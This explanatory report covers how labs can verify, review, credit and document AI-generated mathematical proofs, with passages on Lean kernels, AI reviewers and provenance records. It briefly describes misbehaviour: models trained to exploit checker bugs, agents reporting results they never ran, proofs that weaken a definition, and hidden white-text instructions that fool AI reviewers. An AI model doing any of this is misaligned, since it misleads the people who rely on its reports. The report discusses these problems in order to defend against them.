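A proof that wasn't written to exploit bugs is very unlikely to hit two unrelated ones. But a developer who rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof may unintentionally train it to exploit such bugs. Checking each proof with more kernels makes this harder. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) listed nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn as alternatives to the official kernel, and noted that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. A lab should also publish its Lean files, so that anyone can check them again after a kernel's developers fix a bug.

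### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

OpenAI combined most of these safeguards in its August release, including the index of twelve main statements to read. According to noze, the ten main Lean files contain no `sorry`, declare no new axioms and do not rely on compiled code. The repository also credits two earlier sphere-packing projects whose Lean code it builds on, and includes a folder of Comparator challenge files.

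The list of axioms is better evidence that Lean has verified every step of a proof than the absence of `sorry`, which Quartz (2026) relied on. The two-line "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, doesn't contain `sorry`. The challenge files correctly contain `sorry` where the proofs would go.

To check one of the twelve, a mathematician also has to read the definitions it uses. In the result on *n*-dimensional convex bodies, for example, the largest possible volume is (*n* + 1)^*n* / *n*!. The mathematician would check that the Lean version covers every dimension, defines volume and center of mass in the usual way, and rules out other grid points only in the interior. The one-dimensional case is a good test because the formula gives 2, the length of the interval from −1 to 1, and the only whole number inside that interval is 0.

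Definitions can make the reading longer than expected. Half the examples in *LeanReviewBench* involved ten or more pieces of project code, and two involved more than 4,700. Readers can often skip most of this code. For a theorem about Brownian motion, Qiu and colleagues report that a pruning tool cut the number of pieces to read from 227 to 14.

A theorem can pass all these checks and still be old or uninteresting. Firsching and colleagues put 100 supposedly open problems into a fixed test set and have since marked 17 as solved, but three of those turned out to have answers in the literature already. In its August manuscripts, OpenAI noted that Shuoxing Zhou had independently found a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, partly with AI help. To learn whether a result is new, a lab has to search the literature and ask specialists, who can also judge whether it matters.

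Some proofs also take a lot of work to formalize. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's 18-page unit-distance proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. In some fields, even stating a theorem in Lean is difficult. Browning and colleagues judged that 30 of 207 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* used concepts that would take a major research project to define in Lean. Models are advancing quickly where the definitions exist, and by October 2 users of AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. For the rest, and for anything outside mathematics, a lab needs other checks.

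### Reruns, new data and laboratory tests

For a result that comes from data, the easiest check is to rerun the analysis from scratch. Someone who didn't write the code starts with a clean computer, the raw data and the lab's instructions, and tries to reproduce every number in the paper. This catches missing files, numbers typed in by hand and results that an AI agent reported without running anything. A bad analysis still passes, because rerunning it gives the same wrong answer.

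Testing findings on new data can catch some of these errors. In the earlier example of formulaic health papers, rerunning the code would reproduce all 100 or so chance findings. In a new sample of people, only about five would be significant again, two or three of them with an effect in the same direction.

The lab has to settle the analysis before it looks at the new data. If it keeps adjusting the method until the finding reappears, the new data no longer tests the finding. A lab with only one dataset can set part of it aside at the start, but that won't expose a collection error that affects the whole dataset. The new sample also has to be large enough, or true findings will fail to reappear.

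Checking claims about the physical world may require laboratory tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins to attach to chosen targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in lab tests, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

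That rate is useful for a lab that can test hundreds of designs and keep the ones that work. But if OpenAI had published 100 untested designs as working binders, about 89 of the claims would have been wrong. A lab should therefore release untested designs only as candidates, and include the failures when it reports its tests. Even a protein that binds to its target may have no useful effect.

### How much a sample can tell

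Thorough checks take time, so a lab may check only some of its results. Suppose it picks 50 of 500 at random, and experts find nothing wrong with any of them. If a fraction *p* of all the results are wrong, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − *p*)^50. This is 61% when *p* is 1% and 5% when *p* is 5.8%. By the usual 95% standard, the lab can't rule out an error rate of about 6%, which would mean about 26 wrong results among the 450 that nobody checked. To rule out even five wrong results in the 500, it would have to check about 225 and find no errors.

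Checking only a sample can easily miss errors. In the first four days after OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, the company withdrew or repaired 17 proofs. If each proof came from a different manuscript, a random sample of 50 manuscripts would have had about a 30% chance of missing all of them.

These calculations work only if the lab chooses results at random. A lab that checks only the 50 most famous results, or the 50 easiest to read, learns little about the others. A lab that has formalized some of its proofs should also sample the unformalized ones separately, since they probably contain most of the mistakes. The calculations also assume that the experts catch every error. If they catch only half, the upper limit doubles to about 12%, or 52 of the 450.

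### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read every paper, so they are an attractive alternative to sampling. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model found 55.2% of the errors. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs the same model many times, found 89.7%.

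The tool first divides a paper into sections by theme and gives the harder ones more computing time. Separate agents then check each section, with the whole paper available for reference. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems. If someone instead asked a model to check the paper ten times, and each answer listed ten possible problems with a one-in-ten chance of identifying a fatal error, they would have to read about 100 complaints to find one that matters. In a test on one paper about Banach spaces, a model asked once accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

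The test included only 29 errors, so the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The errors were already public, and the model's training data or the web search may have helped the tool find them. Because every paper in the test contained an error, the test can't show how often the tool wrongly flags a sound proof.

Authors' experience suggests that it does so fairly often. In November 2025, Google offered an earlier version to people submitting papers to the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC promised on its *Experimental Program* page that the program committee would not see the feedback, and warned that the tool might wrongly object when a paper relied on well-known results that specialists don't usually spell out. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant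 Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors had opted in more than 80% of submitted papers by the end.

Of 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 97% would use the tool again, but only 55.8% found its feedback mostly or entirely factual. About 12% said it had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One team learned of an "embarrassingly simple bug" that it had missed for months and that made its proof entirely incorrect. Authors evidently don't mind discarding false objections if the tool sometimes saves them from publishing a mistake. They know their own proofs well enough to tell which objections are false, but a lab releasing proofs that nobody understands lacks that knowledge.

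Satisfied users are probably more likely to answer surveys like this, and the results can depend on who reports them. After a similar trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jayaram and colleagues reported that 90.7% of 733 authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the conference itself reported 73.3% of 869 authors. Both trials used a version of Gemini 2.5, so current models may well do better.

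AI reviewers have caught errors that experts missed. According to zkSecurity, cryptographers celebrated a preprint on very short proofs that a computation is correct, until Gemini found a bug in it. The two authors could not fix the bug, so they withdrew the main claim and kept some of the other results.

A machine reviewer can catch an honest mistake much more easily than it can resist an author trying to fool it. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, presents AI as a possible answer to the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems. For example, an author can hide instructions to the model in white text that human readers won't see. An author with unlimited access to a reviewer can also revise a paper until the objections stop, even if the error remains. Jayaram and colleagues warn that AI feedback can remove a paper's obvious faults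 and make it look stronger than it is, leaving human reviewers with more work.

A lab could do the same to itself by accident if it uses one AI reviewer both to improve its proofs and to approve them, because the errors that remain will tend to be the ones this reviewer misses. It makes sense to keep a different reviewer for the final check and never use it earlier.

The lab can also measure that reviewer's accuracy by planting errors in some sound proofs and counting how many it finds, then submitting proofs that Lean has verified and counting the false alarms. Suppose 50 of 500 results are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors but also objects to one sound result in five. People would have to examine 135 results instead of 500, and the reviewer would miss about five wrong ones. It would miss about 22 if it caught only 55% of the errors, the detection rate of a single request.

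## Getting experts to review and explain the results

Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its definitions, and AI reviewers can find many of the errors in a paper. A lab still needs specialists to tell it whether a result is new, why it matters and how it connects with work people already know, and to write the explanation that others will use.

### What a specialist notices

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system then formalized the proofs in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in the 2012 contest that picks China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer could confirm the proof, but recognizing the problem took someone who knew the contest or where to look.

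Labs can easily make this mistake if they rely on lists of open problems. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the online Erdős database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Sawhney and Sellke reported existing partial progress on ten of the problems and corrected a misprint in another.

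Specialists can also work out what a theorem is useful for. In October, OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that beats exhaustive search (trying every possibility) on large enough inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large the inputs must be, which the paper doesn't state. The version of the algorithm that achieves the main theorem's bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The disproof removes the basis for many theoretical arguments but will never speed up a real computation.

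Szeider's note also addresses a complaint about the formal proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's Lean theorem is weaker than the one the company announced. Szeider agrees that its bound is weaker but finds it still subexponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. A reader without his training would have struggled to tell whether the difference mattered.

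A good explanation takes longer to produce than any of these judgments. The writer has to separate the one or two new ideas from the routine steps, work through a small example, and state where the method stops working. Other mathematicians can then try the ideas on their own problems. After the May unit-distance proof, for instance, specialists had to understand the construction before they could calculate the size of the improvement or apply similar ideas to sums and products.

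### Grading answers to 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work experts still have to do after an AI agent has filtered its own answers. The agent was run on 700 problems that the Erdős database listed as open. It checked its answers in ordinary language, without Lean, and kept 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded these and reached a clear verdict on 200.

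| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The filter removed nearly 500 answers before expert review, but about two-thirds of the answers it passed were wrong. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 relied on loose wording or a missing condition in the question, which often made them trivial. A misprint in a database can have the same effect.

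*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of the last 13 answers seemed to be new solutions that the AI had found by itself, while earlier solutions turned up in the literature for the other eight. The experts therefore graded 40 answers for each one that seemed new. The paper also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because some of the 13 answers were already in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

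Formalization would have removed the 137 flawed answers, but it might well have passed all of the other 63 if the Lean statements had followed the database's wording exactly. Only about 8% of those 63 were new answers to the intended question. Models have become much better at proving things since this study, so the share of flawed answers is probably far lower now, but a stronger model can still correctly answer a badly worded question.

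### First Proof

The first round of First Proof tested whether a lab could tell which of its own proofs were right. On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, smaller theorems that lead up to a larger result, from their own research. They already had unpublished proofs of all ten. Contestants had about a week, and the rules barred humans from contributing mathematical ideas.

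First Proof's organizers tested the problems on AI models, which confidently offered a proof of each, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. An archived copy of organizer Martin Hairer's website also contained a sketch of a proof for the first, though the models failed to fill in its gaps. Even the experts who wrote the problems had trouble making sure they were new.

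OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six that same day. By February 20, after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis, the company decided that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. It then said "at least five" attempts, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct, with several others still under review.

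This is a respectable record for a lab judging its own work. If each of six proofs has an 85% chance of being right, about one will be wrong on average. But OpenAI could not have said in advance which one. It found out within a week because the proofs were public and the people who had set the problems were paying attention. Few proofs in a bulk release will get that much attention.

People had also helped the model, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts at some problems. The experts were therefore assessing proofs that already included some of their own work.

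Correctness was also easier to judge than originality because, as Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett, "nothing in math is totally without precedent". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, thought the correct AI proofs had the flavor of 19th-century mathematics, which a grader would have missed by marking them only right or wrong.

### Consulting experts in private

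A lab can show a result to a few specialists before anyone else sees it. The lab usually chooses them, as OpenAI did in May when it gave several mathematicians early access to the unit-distance proof. AGMAI, which advised OpenAI on how to present the October manuscripts, is more independent because its unpaid members decided who would join and can speak publicly about anything they weren't told in confidence. Hairer adds that the Institute for Advanced Study provides their legal, technical and communications support, that nobody outside the group takes part in their conversations, and that they may ask anyone for advice.

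Confidential review works well for catching a fatal error before it embarrasses the lab or misleads anyone, but it works poorly for finding out whether a result is new, because reviewers can't show the proof to colleagues and draw on what they know. Roman Sauer recognized his own trick in two of the October proofs only because he could read them.

Private reviewers get the least credit. If they find a fatal error, the paper never appears and nobody hears about their work. If they find nothing, the lab may quote them in its announcement, which makes them look more like supporters than critics. A lab can reduce this problem by publishing the reviewers' reports, including their objections, if the reviewers agree.

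### Companion papers

In a companion paper, outside mathematicians explain a result under their own names, and the lab publishes the paper alongside the proof. OpenAI requested the companion paper for the unit-distance result, though it is unclear whether the company paid the authors. They were evidently free to be lukewarm, as Thomas Bloom was.

Readers get an explanation on the day the result is announced, and the experts who write it get a paper that others can cite. But the lab chooses the experts and decides when to announce the result, so experts who found a proof dull or derivative might never get the chance to say so. A lab could fix this by agreeing beforehand that the experts may publish whatever they conclude, even if the lab drops the announcement.

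Producing companion papers for hundreds of results at once would also be hard. It took several mathematicians to produce the May paper on a single proof, and OpenAI's October release covered 372 families of proofs.

Credit matters more to younger mathematicians, who can't spend months on work that hiring committees ignore. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss this and related problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics "an important contribution". It recommends that departments put less weight on being first to prove something, particularly when AI can easily supply the argument. It also recommends that papers using a result cite the account most helpful to readers, which would send citations to the people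 who explain a result well.

These changes are sensible but are only recommendations. Until hiring committees adopt them, a postdoc who spends a semester explaining an AI-generated proof takes a career risk that a tenured professor does not.

### Shepherds

OpenAI chose the shepherds for its three October 26 results, but the shepherds could add anyone to their groups. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that three academics run the review of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof, without pay or a nondisclosure agreement. In what appears to be their open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they say that OpenAI has told them of a "claimed refutation" and that their names may appear in connection with its release. They also explain their perspective and invite other theoretical computer scientists to take part.

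An open group like this can use knowledge that no private reader has, and nobody needs the lab's permission to criticize the proof. But volunteers work when they have time. According to Novaknown, no human had confirmed the proof by November 28, a month after its release. The delay is little reason to doubt the proof, since two referees needed a whole summer to check Andrew Wiles's proof, and Lean has verified a version strong enough to refute the hypothesis. But it leaves computer scientists who need to rebuild arguments on some other assumption waiting for an explanation.

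Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day as OpenAI but has no comparable group. Novaknown reports that, by Anthropic's account, AI models wrote the Lean proof and other copies of them reviewed it. Lean checks the logic no matter who wrote the proof, so this is less of a problem than the headline suggests. But the models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and people should repeat that comparison. Specialists who have spent a month on OpenAI's argument would be well placed to examine Anthropic's too, and to say whether the two share an idea.

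Shepherds don't yet have a settled form of credit. The physicists writing up the quantum field theory result will presumably be named as authors on their account, but someone who answers fifty questions from a study group may get only a line of thanks. The Harvard report suggests listing who did the analysis, checking, writing and editing, as large groups in laboratory science do.

For a bulk release, shepherds organized by field look like the best of these arrangements. One group could sort through all the results in its field, find the few that deserve a companion paper, and send doubtful ones to specialists in the relevant topic. Before the release, a lab could still privately consult a few people about results that might be wrong or dangerous.

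### How many hours 722 manuscripts would take

Giving each of the 722 October manuscripts an ordinary review of about nine hours would take experts roughly 6,500 hours. But nine hours is enough only when the authors have already checked the proof, and here the experts would have to do much more of the checking themselves.

The estimate below assumes that specialists judge novelty and importance once for each family of results. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 main results, which the estimate treats as belonging to 300 separate manuscripts. Specialists compare those results with their Lean statements and check the other 422 manuscripts by hand, which takes about four times as long as a normal review. Someone then spends a month full-time understanding and explaining each family. The hours per task are guesses.

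| Task | Assumption | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge novelty and importance | 4 hours for each of 372 families | 1,500 |
| Compare Lean statements with papers | 2 hours for each of 300 manuscripts | 600 |
| Check proofs without a Lean version | 40 hours for each of 422 manuscripts | 16,900 |
| Understand and explain | 160 hours for each of 372 families | 59,500 |
| **Total** | | **78,500** |

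One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 44 years to review and explain the results. Explanation takes up three-quarters of that time, so the total depends mostly on how long each explanation takes and how many results deserve one. If explaining each family of results took three months instead of one, the total would be nearly 200,000 hours.

Specialists could also explain only the most important results. Leech and colleagues report that the release included solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important. If those 90 each belong to a different family, checking everything but explaining only them would take about 33,000 hours. AI models may rank importance poorly, but if specialists chose what to explain, they would probably also leave out most families.

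Reviewers could save some work by first checking the papers that others rely on. If they find an error, they can put off reading the proofs that depend on it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that one sign mistake led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, two of which depended on the faulty work.

Even the 78,500 hours are only about 0.06% of the time that reviewers in all fields spent reviewing for journals in 2020. But the hours aren't interchangeable. A probabilist with a free month can't check a proof about algebraic groups, and in some specialties a few dozen people would have to do all the work alongside their teaching and their own research.

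At $100 an hour, including overhead, the full job would cost about $7.8 million. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate computing costs of $100 to $1,000 per result, or $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372 families. On these assumptions, understanding the results would cost roughly 20 to 200 times as much as finding them.

### Who pays, and who decides

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, AGMAI proposes a procedure for results that nobody yet understands. In the second step, the lab should fund the work of understanding them, with the amount depending on how important and complex they are. AGMAI wants separate, existing nonprofit institutions that already have procedures for awarding grants to choose who gets the money, rather than the lab or AGMAI itself.

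Experts who take a lab's money directly have a reason to go easy on its proofs, while experts who take nothing are donating their time to a company. Having a foundation choose the recipients addresses both problems, because it can pay a critic of the lab to examine the lab's work, and the critic doesn't have to please the lab to get the next grant. It also makes sense for AGMAI to exclude itself, since its members would otherwise be distributing money from companies they advise.

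On October 15, nine days after the bulk release, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort, funded jointly with OpenAI and Anthropic, to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million and that the announcements didn't give separate amounts for the other two. The foundation will award the money through a proposal process and support workshops, conferences and work on standards for reviewing AI-assisted results.

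That is close to what AGMAI asked for, with a few differences. The $15 million is part money and part resources, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply AI tools and computing to researchers who receive grants. These may be useful, but they don't pay for a postdoc's time. The pledge is also a fixed sum, while the number of results keeps growing. OpenAI's $5 million has to cover much else, but even if all of it were cash and went to the October manuscripts, it would buy 50,000 hours at the rate above, enough to check everything and explain the 90 leading results but not all 372 families.

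Grants also arrive after the first rush of work. A Simons Foundation call for grants to institutes working on mathematics and AI, which may draw on the same money, had a deadline of December 1. Anyone who started reading the manuscripts in October had to do it on a university salary or in their spare time. A lab planning a bulk release could give the money to a foundation months earlier, so that the first grants are ready when the results come out.

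### Are academics cleaning up after the labs?

Some mathematicians think the arrangement is wrong, whoever pays. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In their view, a company picks the problems and gets the headlines, then leaves academics to find the mistakes, trace the earlier work and make the proofs readable. OpenAI's description of its manuscripts as "raw research data" gives this view some support, as does Pearl's report that the company had handed its October 26 results to shepherds "for completion".

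AGMAI's reply is partly that labs should do some of the work themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians. Before releasing a result, it wants the lab to search the literature for related ideas, cite whoever had them first, and have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction. Experts then mainly have to understand the result, which many of them would want to do with any important proof. Nobody has to volunteer, and explaining a deep theorem well is more valuable than cleaning up.

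The reply works if the lab has done its share of the checking, but it is weaker if reviewers have to spend their first week finding missing citations and sign errors, as some readers of the October manuscripts probably did. Taking part is also not always voluntary. A doctoral student whose thesis problem appears in a release has to read the proof whether or not she wanted one, and a grant doesn't replace the problem she has lost.

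Funders should therefore leave specialists free to ignore results. If a group of topologists reads twenty correct proofs and decides only two are worth explaining, the foundation should pay for the time they spent deciding, and the lab shouldn't press them to write up the other eighteen.

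## Preparing the paper and the record that accompanies it

AGMAI recommends that before labs hand an AI-generated result to specialists, they credit the earlier work behind the proof and rewrite the model's output as an ordinary mathematical paper. It also recommends a public record of how the lab obtained each result and how far anyone has checked it.

### Crediting ideas the model may have found by itself

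*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks labs to cite the papers that introduced the ideas in a proof, even if the model discovered those ideas independently. Human mathematicians do the same when they prove a lemma and later find it in an earlier paper.

Independence is hard to establish for a model anyway, because the 1987 paper may have been in its training data and even the lab may be unable to tell whether the model recalled the argument or worked it out. The mathematician Melanie Wood, who co-wrote the companion paper on the unit-distance proof, told Scientific American in May that she and her colleagues had recognized very similar ideas in the literature that the proof didn't credit. She said a human who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice. Under AGMAI's rule, nobody has to settle what the model knew. The rule also helps readers,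 who may find the idea better explained in the older paper.

OpenAI again faced criticism over how it credited earlier work in August, days after it released ten results from its Astra model. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented it as new. Miller said the company was deliberately ignoring earlier work, called the pattern "completely systematic", and thought it pointed to research misconduct.

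The complaint about the non-sofic group was milder. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues traced the argument's key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had claimed in its press release that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later reworded this. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new argument creative.

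OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned "small updates" to the paper that week. But the complaints were about credit, and most mathematicians would want to make more than small updates if they learned that a central argument had come from someone else's paper.

The evidence is stronger for poor scholarship than for misconduct. US federal rules count plagiarism as research misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless, and the article gives no evidence that OpenAI's staff knew about Miller's paper. But Wood had publicly described the same fault more than two months earlier, so the company had reason to expect it, and each new case will be harder to excuse as an oversight.

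OpenAI was more careful about crediting code. According to noze, it recorded that it had contacted the authors whose Lean code it reused from two sphere-packing projects. A program can list the files a project imports, but finding out where an argument came from requires a literature search.

In October 2025 the company had made a more basic mistake when Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken existing answers from the internet. Weil's post is no longer online.

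The model found ten overlooked solutions to problems that a public database listed as open, and anyone who relied on the database could benefit from learning that these solutions existed. Futurism's *Do the Math* compared this to copying someone else's homework, which understates what the model did. The mistake was to announce the solutions as new. Such a model can also help with the literature search that AGMAI wants, provided the lab runs the search before making an announcement.

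Searching the literature for the problem itself would have prevented the 2025 mistake but not the August ones, where the theorems were new and the uncredited ideas were inside the proofs. A lab has to break each proof into its main ideas and search for each one, using the vocabulary of neighboring fields as well as the paper's own. It can then contact the researchers who wrote the most closely related papers. They are the most likely to notice missing credit, and if nobody asks them before the release, they will probably notice it afterward.

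### Turning the output into a readable paper

AGMAI wants the rewritten paper to state its theorems precisely, and it warns against papers "full of wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". For example, a model might invent the name "beacon family" for a dominating set, which graph theorists have studied for decades. Specialists would have to translate the term as they read. A search for "beacon family" would also miss the earlier work, so the paper might fail to credit it.

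A good introduction explains what earlier papers proved and what the new one adds. It should also identify the hard step, because a model may write about that step and the routine ones in the same tone.

Rewriting can introduce mistakes. A model that tidies up a proof may drop an assumption from the theorem, and the Lean version will then match the old draft but not the published paper. The lab should check the final text. AGMAI strongly encourages labs to publish the original output too, and suggests machine-readable links between the paper and the Lean code. These links let a reader go straight from a theorem to its formal version and compare the two.

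The group accepts that current models may not cite or explain as well as mathematicians do, and that people may have to finish the work with the lab's support. It still expects labs to do their best. This is reasonable because one rewrite by the lab saves every reader from having to decipher a bad draft.

### What belongs in the record

The accompanying record combines a provenance record, the published account of how the lab made the result, with the result's verification status. For each result, AGMAI asks labs to publish:

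- the name of the model and the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost of computation
- the formalization status, if the Lean proof is missing or incomplete
- how the lab came to use AI on that particular problem

A lab that releases many results at once should add a document in which it lists them all, explains how it chose the problems, and reports how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

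The prompts show how much help people gave the model. A model that receives only the conjecture has done more of the work than one that receives a three-page outline of the proof. The reasoning summary can save specialists time by showing which approaches the model tried and abandoned. Other researchers can use the time and cost to judge whether they have the resources for a similar attempt.

An account of how the lab chose the problem can help settle disputes such as the one between Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI over why the company took up Navier–Stokes. A dated note written when OpenAI chose the problem would have given outsiders something to check, though they would still have had to trust the date.

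*An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization* describes a small pilot with 24 attempts to formalize results about differential privacy, a mathematical way of protecting individuals in a dataset. For each attempt, the software saved the model's transcript, the Lean file, the log from running Lean, and a check of the theorem's statement and definitions. It also saved a fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the prompt. Labs should publish these items together, because a reader with only the Lean log would see that Lean had accepted the file but could not tell whether the model had changed a definition and proved a weaker theorem.

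### Why failures matter

Suppose a lab announces that its model has solved 20 open problems. If the model tried 25, it succeeded 80% of the time, and a mathematician with a similar problem has good reason to ask for access to it. If it tried 2,000, it succeeded 1% of the time, and the 20 may be problems that nobody had seriously attempted. At $200 an attempt, each solution cost $250 in the first case and $20,000 in the second.

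The number of failed attempts also affects how much readers should trust proofs that Lean hasn't verified, because models often produce a confident proof even when they haven't solved the problem. If the lab's checks miss 1% of wrong proofs, five failures in 25 attempts would add 0.05 false solutions on average. Nearly 2,000 failures would add about 20, enough to account for every solution the lab announced.

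The number of tests that fail to reach significance can change how much the significant ones show. Twenty significant findings from 25 tests would be strong evidence that most of the effects were real, but twenty from 2,000 would give no reason to believe any of them, since chance alone would produce more, as in the example of the formulaic health papers.

A lab can make its success rate look better by leaving out problems it considers too hard to be comparable, or by adding easy ones. It could avoid suspicion by publishing the full list of problems, with the number of attempts at each. A doctoral student could then look up whether the model had tried her problem and failed, which would be much more useful to her than the overall success rate.

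### The formalization.yaml file and its labels

For proofs in Lean, AGMAI asks labs to provide copyright notices, a challenge file for Comparator and a file named formalization.yaml. YAML is a plain-text format of labeled entries that people and programs can read. This file describes the result in ordinary language and records its sources, who or what wrote the proof, how faithful the Lean version is, and what kind of review it has had. According to noze, OpenAI's file for the August release listed Astra as the model, Codex as the software framework and one week as the time taken.

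In August, *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs that requires a formalization.yaml file. When someone submits a project, Comparator checks that it proves exactly the theorem in the challenge file. A language model then judges whether the description in formalization.yaml appears to match that theorem. Comparator's check is mechanical, but the language model's verdict may vary between runs. Tao stresses that the two checks together fall well short of peer review.

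Palomar provides a template that makes careless records harder to submit. Fields such as the review status start with invalid values, and the submitter has to replace each one before the file passes. The submitter also has to label every source with one of five relationships: "formalizes", "adapts", "independently-proves", "background" or "other". A new proof of a published theorem requires the label "independently-proves", which forces the submitter to consider whether the theorem is already known.

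These labels are less useful for crediting ideas. If a theorem first appears in the Lean project, earlier papers can only be labelled "background" or "other". A paper that supplied the central argument then gets the same label as general reading, so the written paper has to explain the difference.

In OpenAI's August file, "agent-reviewed" means that AI agents did the reviewing. The label is accurate, but readers can't learn from it alone which model reviewed the work, whether the same model wrote the proof, or what it looked for. The Palomar *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* gives readers more than a verdict by publishing its review comments alongside the exact statement.

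*Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization*, posted on GitHub by loefflerd, proposes a much stricter label. An independent Lean expert, who gives their name or represents an established body, must find the code satisfactory in nine areas. These include accuracy and citations, but most concern whether other people can read the code and build on it. A correct proof could easily fail on those grounds, so the lack of this label is not by itself a reason to doubt a theorem.

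Some projects label code by whether a person has reviewed it. Axiom Math's *Stacks Project in Lean* formalizes a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Lean checks the proofs in both parts of the project. StacksCore contains code that a person has compared with the original and improved to the standard of Lean's main library, while StacksFrontier contains code by AI agents that still needs this review.

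Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* states, in a single notice for the whole collection, that Lean has accepted the code without `sorry` but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers. The notice is accurate, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked the particular theorem a reader needs.

AGMAI wants labs to formalize proofs as far as possible, but some of the people who know Lean best worry about haste. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but says a badly run effort would probably do "lasting damage". The risk seems greatest for definitions and theorems that others will build on. If a lab formalizes a proof only to check it, the lab can label the code accordingly and keep it out of shared libraries until someone has reviewed it. If formalization would delay the paper too long, AGMAI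 lets the lab release the paper first and state what is missing. For instance, the lab might state that Lean has verified everything except some standard results that mathematicians already accept.

### A complete record for an invented theorem

The lab, theorem and papers in this example are invented. A network here is a finite set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and two points are neighbors if a line joins them.

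*Theorem. In any network of n points where every point has at least four neighbors, it is possible to choose at most 9n/25 points so that every other point has a chosen neighbor.*

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
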